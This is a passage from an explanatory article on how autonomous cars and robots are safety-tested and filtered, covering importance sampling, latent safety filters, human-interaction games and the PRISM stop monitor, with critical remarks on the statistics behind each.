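√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

Estimating the probability of an accident with an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated accidents. If the probability is one in a million per drive, that takes about 100 million simulated drives.

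Importance sampling reduces the number of drives needed by drawing them from a more dangerous distribution. Each drive gets a weight, which is its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimated accident rate is the sum of the weights of all drives that end in an accident, divided by the total number of drives. Suppose accidents happen once in a million drives in normal traffic but once in 100 drives in the simulation, and each accident has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is still one in a million, because 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000, but it takes only about 10,000 simulated drives to observe 100 accidents.

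Zhao began to apply this idea to driving at the University of Michigan. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) deals with human drivers who change lanes in the path of an automated car. The researchers fitted a statistical model of lane changes to recordings of ordinary driving, then altered it to make risky manoeuvres more common. They had chosen the alterations by hand in earlier work, but now used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of drives, shifts the model towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. The weights then converted the results into estimates for normal traffic.

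Equal weights are an ideal case, and a badly chosen distribution can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose half of all accidents come from cars that cut in and half from pedestrians who step into the road. If the simulation makes only the first kind more common, 10,000 drives will almost certainly contain no pedestrian accident. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. Importance sampling also cannot correct errors in the traffic model, such as those caused by recordings with too few aggressive drivers.

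*SafeBench* (2022), a platform that Zhao's lab helped to build, tests several driving programs on the same difficult scenarios to show which performs best and how each one fails. One part of the software runs the programs. Another generates the scenarios by controlling pedestrians, nearby vehicles, the road layout and traffic lights, and a third scores each program's performance. Turning the scores into an accident rate would require knowing how often each scenario occurs in real traffic.

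Waymo, the driverless taxi company, instead compares its cars' crash record on public roads with that of human drivers.

### Simulated people

Zhao also co-founded SafeWorld, a company that tests robots in simulated encounters with people. On 5 October 2026 it announced $12.2 million in seed funding from investors including Carnegie Mellon's endowment. *SafeWorld*, a profile by a16z Speedrun, one of the two lead investors, gives the company's founding year as 2025 and lists six employees.

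According to SafeWorld, customers can build scenarios from past incidents, safety standards and a robot's own logs. The software runs the robot through thousands of variations in which simulated people move realistically and react to it. Customers can repeat the tests after every software update. The company says it is running early pilots with major carmakers, warehouse automation firms and medical device makers.

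The announcement contains no evidence that real accidents can be predicted from the simulated people. One test would be to forecast how often a robot will come too close to workers in a particular warehouse and compare the forecast with what happens there. Even thousands of variations without a collision show only that the robot rarely hits the simulated people. Its collision rate in the warehouse could be much higher if real workers turn around, reach out or stumble in ways that the simulated ones do not.

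## Trials on physical robots and around people

Some failures are hard to simulate. To keep a robot arm from spilling sweets from an open bag, a safety filter has to predict how the soft bag folds and how the sweets slide inside it. Nakamura and colleagues considered existing simulators inadequate for such problems, so they built a filter that learns from recordings of a physical robot.

### A filter that learns from camera images

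Their latent safety filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot will sense next after a given action. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers describing the scene. A second network predicts the next latent state from the most recent ones and the robot's actions.

For the task of picking up a bag of sweets without spilling them, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs of a Franka arm with two cameras, one on its wrist. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. The training data must include spills because the model cannot learn to predict an outcome that is missing from it.

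The next step is to train a classifier that recognises failure in the latent state. The lead author marked the frame in each run where a spill became visible, which took about two and a half hours in total. The classifier learns from these labels to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative number for failures. This output is the margin ℓ in the safety Bellman equation, so nobody has to write a formula for a spill.

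A program then solves the equation using the world model's predictions. Each camera image becomes nearly 100,000 numbers, far too many to solve the equation on a grid, so the program uses reinforcement learning to approximate the safety value V and the best evasive action. It practises on predicted runs that start from real recorded images, so this training spills no more sweets.

When the robot is in use, the filter predicts where the base policy's next action would lead and computes V for that state, 15 times a second. In the trials with the sweets, the filter took over when V fell to 0.3 rather than zero, to allow for errors and delays.

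### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first test was a simulated car driving at 1 m/s near a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter learned from images of 2,000 random drives and classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984. This score combines the share of states labelled safe that are safe with the share of safe states that the filter recognises, and a perfect score is 1. A filter that received the car's true position scored 0.987. The image-based filter avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states in which one was avoidable, and the other filter did so from 246.

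In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The base policy had been trained with a penalty for knocking them over, but still did so in 18 of 50 runs. The latent safety filter reduced this to 10, and the arm completed the task in the other 40. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Another filter, based on the constrained Markov decision process, still allowed 11 failures at its stricter setting, and the arm left the task unfinished in 35 runs.

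For the physical trials, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad base policy. It imitated people who lifted the bag by its closed end, which was harmless during the demonstrations because the researchers had sealed the opening. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it spilled only one. The filter did not hinder a better policy, trained to lift the bag by its middle, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

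With four spills in fifteen runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true spill rate is about 8% to 55%. The 63.6% fall was also measured on a policy designed to fail, and a filter has less to correct in a policy that rarely spills.

The same filter prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognises these as bags of sweets but that the world model has not learned how a stiffer bag moves. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues also show a more severe failure when neither camera can see the bag's opening.

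Nakamura and colleagues solved the Bellman equation only approximately, and even an assurance limited to the training data would require an exact solution. They have no bound on the combined errors of the world model, the classifier and V.

### Unfamiliar scenes

A world model can make confident predictions about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy give the example of a simulated car that enters a forbidden area the training data doesn't cover. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

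To address this, they train several additional networks (five in the physical trials) to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions are similar in familiar scenes and tend to differ in unfamiliar ones. The measure of disagreement excludes the random variation that the networks predict, because a familiar scene can also be unpredictable.

To decide how much disagreement is too much, the researchers kept 30 recorded runs out of training. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its time steps stay below. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. If a new run resembles the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that 90% or more of its steps will stay below the threshold. This method, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms in familiar scenes but not the number of unfamiliar scenes the filter will miss.

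The filter treats any disagreement above the threshold as a failure and solves the Bellman equation again, so the robot also avoids states that lead to unfamiliar ones. An extended version stops the robot when even the best evasive action would lead to too much disagreement.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a physical arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 82% of the replays with the original latent filter and in 8% with the new one. This is a large improvement, but the test measured only whether the tower stayed standing, so an arm that never moved would have had a collapse rate of 0%.

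Seo and colleagues also recorded whether the arm finished a similar task in simulation. Across 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the original, but it still had the highest rate of safe success, at 72%. They point out that low disagreement among the networks doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since all of them can make the same mistake.

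All these filters learn in advance what counts as failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply, while the robot is in use, an image of the outcome to avoid.

### Smoother corrections and needless refusals

A filter that switches abruptly to the safest action can prevent the robot from doing its task. With the bag of sweets, the arm may avoid a spill by never lifting the bag. The gentler filter, which picks the safe action closest to the base policy's choice, needs a V that changes gradually as the robot approaches danger. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in June 2026) explains why the original latent filter's V does not change gradually.

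One reason is that the classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so its output jumps at the edge of the failure set and is nearly constant elsewhere. Most actions then look equally safe until just before failure. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the steepness of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of the margin. A smooth margin is then enough to make V smooth, though an upper bound cannot show that it is necessary. They keep the same labels and train the classifier with an added penalty on steep changes in its output.

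The other reason is that V learned mainly from the actions of the evasive policy. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the program has little data for comparing different ways of grasping it. The new method also trains on the base policy's actions. On a physical Franka arm, it completed the task safely in 80% of runs, compared with 38% for abrupt switching. In simulation, its corrections were 45% smoother.

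The latent state can also make a filter too cautious. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have almost the same latent state, the filter has to reject both or accept both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, from two universities in San Diego, measured this effect in a simulated maze. A planner had to steer a ball to a goal past a block that appeared only in the camera images.

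The researchers grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a dangerous one. With an ordinary world model, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one, compared with 44% to 46% with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

Practical filters can make finer distinctions, so Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on each kind of latent state and set its threshold so that about 2% of dangerous actions got through. The filter that used the ordinary world model's latent states blocked 30% of safe actions, and the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals. With the separate encoder, the filter blocked 16% of safe actions and the planner reached 72% of the goals, the same as with no filter. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training, as Seo and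 colleagues do, did not help, since that filter blocked 32% of safe actions.

The ordinary world model had dropped the block from its latent state, although the block was visible in the images. Its filter met the overall limit of about 2% but accepted 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block. A filter can therefore meet an average limit over all dangers and still fail to detect one of them reliably. These filters were simpler than Bajcsy's and used braking as their only evasive action. The study covers one maze and one world model.

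### People who react to the robot

Assuming the worst of people makes a robot too cautious, and in practice people adapt. If a robot reaches for one mug, the person beside it may take something else. Changliu Liu and Bajcsy worked on this together in Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*. Their method, SLIDE, treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision and the person tries to prevent it:

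V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min_r max_h V(x⁺) } }

Here x is the current state, x⁺ the next one, r the robot's action and h the person's. The number g is positive in a collision, and l is zero or negative once the robot has reached a goal. Low values are good in this formula, unlike in the safety Bellman equation. If V is zero or less, the robot can reach a goal safely whatever the person does.

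SLIDE narrows down what the person might do. A neural network receives the robot's plan for the next two seconds and predicts several ways the person may move during the next second, with a probability for each. The opponent in the game may choose only actions that fit a sufficiently likely prediction. The predictions and their probabilities are also part of the state x, so the robot can plan for how they will change as it watches the person.

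The tests used two simulated arms, one for the robot and one for the person, at a table with two mugs and two bottles. Pandya and colleagues compared five controllers over 1,000 random trials:

| Robot's controller | Collisions | Task completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Basic safe set algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Game against a worst-case person | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
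| Game with predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE finished about a quarter faster than the controller that assumed the worst case. It had 19 collisions, compared with 14 for the other controller, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The person in these trials was simulated and always tried to pick a different kind of object from the robot's, switching targets when the robot seemed to be going for the same kind. The researchers generated the prediction network's training data with the same rule, so the network was trained on the behaviour it had to predict. In one example, the person refuses to switch and the robot chooses another object. Real people may also hesitate, change their minds twice or not notice the robot, and only trials with real people can show how often a robot using SLIDE would then collide.

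### Whether a humanoid robot can stop

Cutting the power can safely stop an industrial arm fixed to the floor, but it would make a humanoid robot fall over. A humanoid needs a program that brings it to a stable standing position, and that program can also fail, for instance by swinging an arm into a table. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a project of Liu's lab and Siemens, presents PRISM, a neural network that predicts whether an emergency stop started from the robot's current state would succeed.

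The robot, a Unitree G1, took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and put it down. The researchers recorded its states during real runs, loaded them into a simulator and triggered the stopping program from each one. A state counted as unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit something. PRISM learned from these results in several rounds, using a form of importance sampling to concentrate new simulations where its predictions had been worst.

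On five real runs not used in training, PRISM caught 94.1% of unsafe states but passed only 70.0% of safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would probably never finish its task. Sun and colleagues used simulated stops to decide which recorded states were unsafe, so these figures measure how well PRISM predicts the simulator's results, which may be wrong for the physical robot.

A network trained on evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs correctly classified 93.3% of unsafe states and 77.3% of safe ones. It needed 6,820 simulated stops, compared with 4,099 for PRISM. PRISM's sampling therefore mainly reduces computation rather than improving accuracy.

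PRISM's detection of unsafe states depends more on floor friction than on the robot's internal settings. When the researchers raised the friction in simulation, the detection rate fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. They suggest that the feet can no longer slip a little during a hard stop, so the robot tips over. PRISM was not trained on such falls.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless claim that PRISM can meet Safety Integrity Level 2, because it can detect more than 99% of unsafe states. These levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. If a function is needed no more than once a year, level 2 requires it to fail on fewer than 1% of those occasions. If it is needed more often, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

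The claim rests on a detection rate of 99.38% in simulation, so PRISM missed 0.62% of unsafe states. That would satisfy the 1% limit, but this robot would need the monitor far more than once a year, since around 30% of the states sampled from its simulated work were unsafe. Even if it faced only one dangerous situation an hour, missing 0.62% would cause 6,200 dangerous failures in a million hours. The standard also covers the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the stop, whereas the 99.38% covers only the prediction. On the five real runs, PRISM missed 5.9% of unsafe states, which would exceed even the 1% limit.

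At the setting that gives this high detection rate, PRISM also passes only 62.05% of safe states. Sun and colleagues define the threshold as the lowest acceptable probability of a successful stop, so a higher threshold should flag more states, but in their results it flags fewer. As the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.57, detection falls from 99.38% to 81.52%, and the share of safe states that pass rises to 98.86%. This pattern would make sense if the network's output measured the danger of a state rather than the chance of stopping safely. An engineer who followed the written definition and raised the threshold for extra safety would make the monitor miss more unsafe states.
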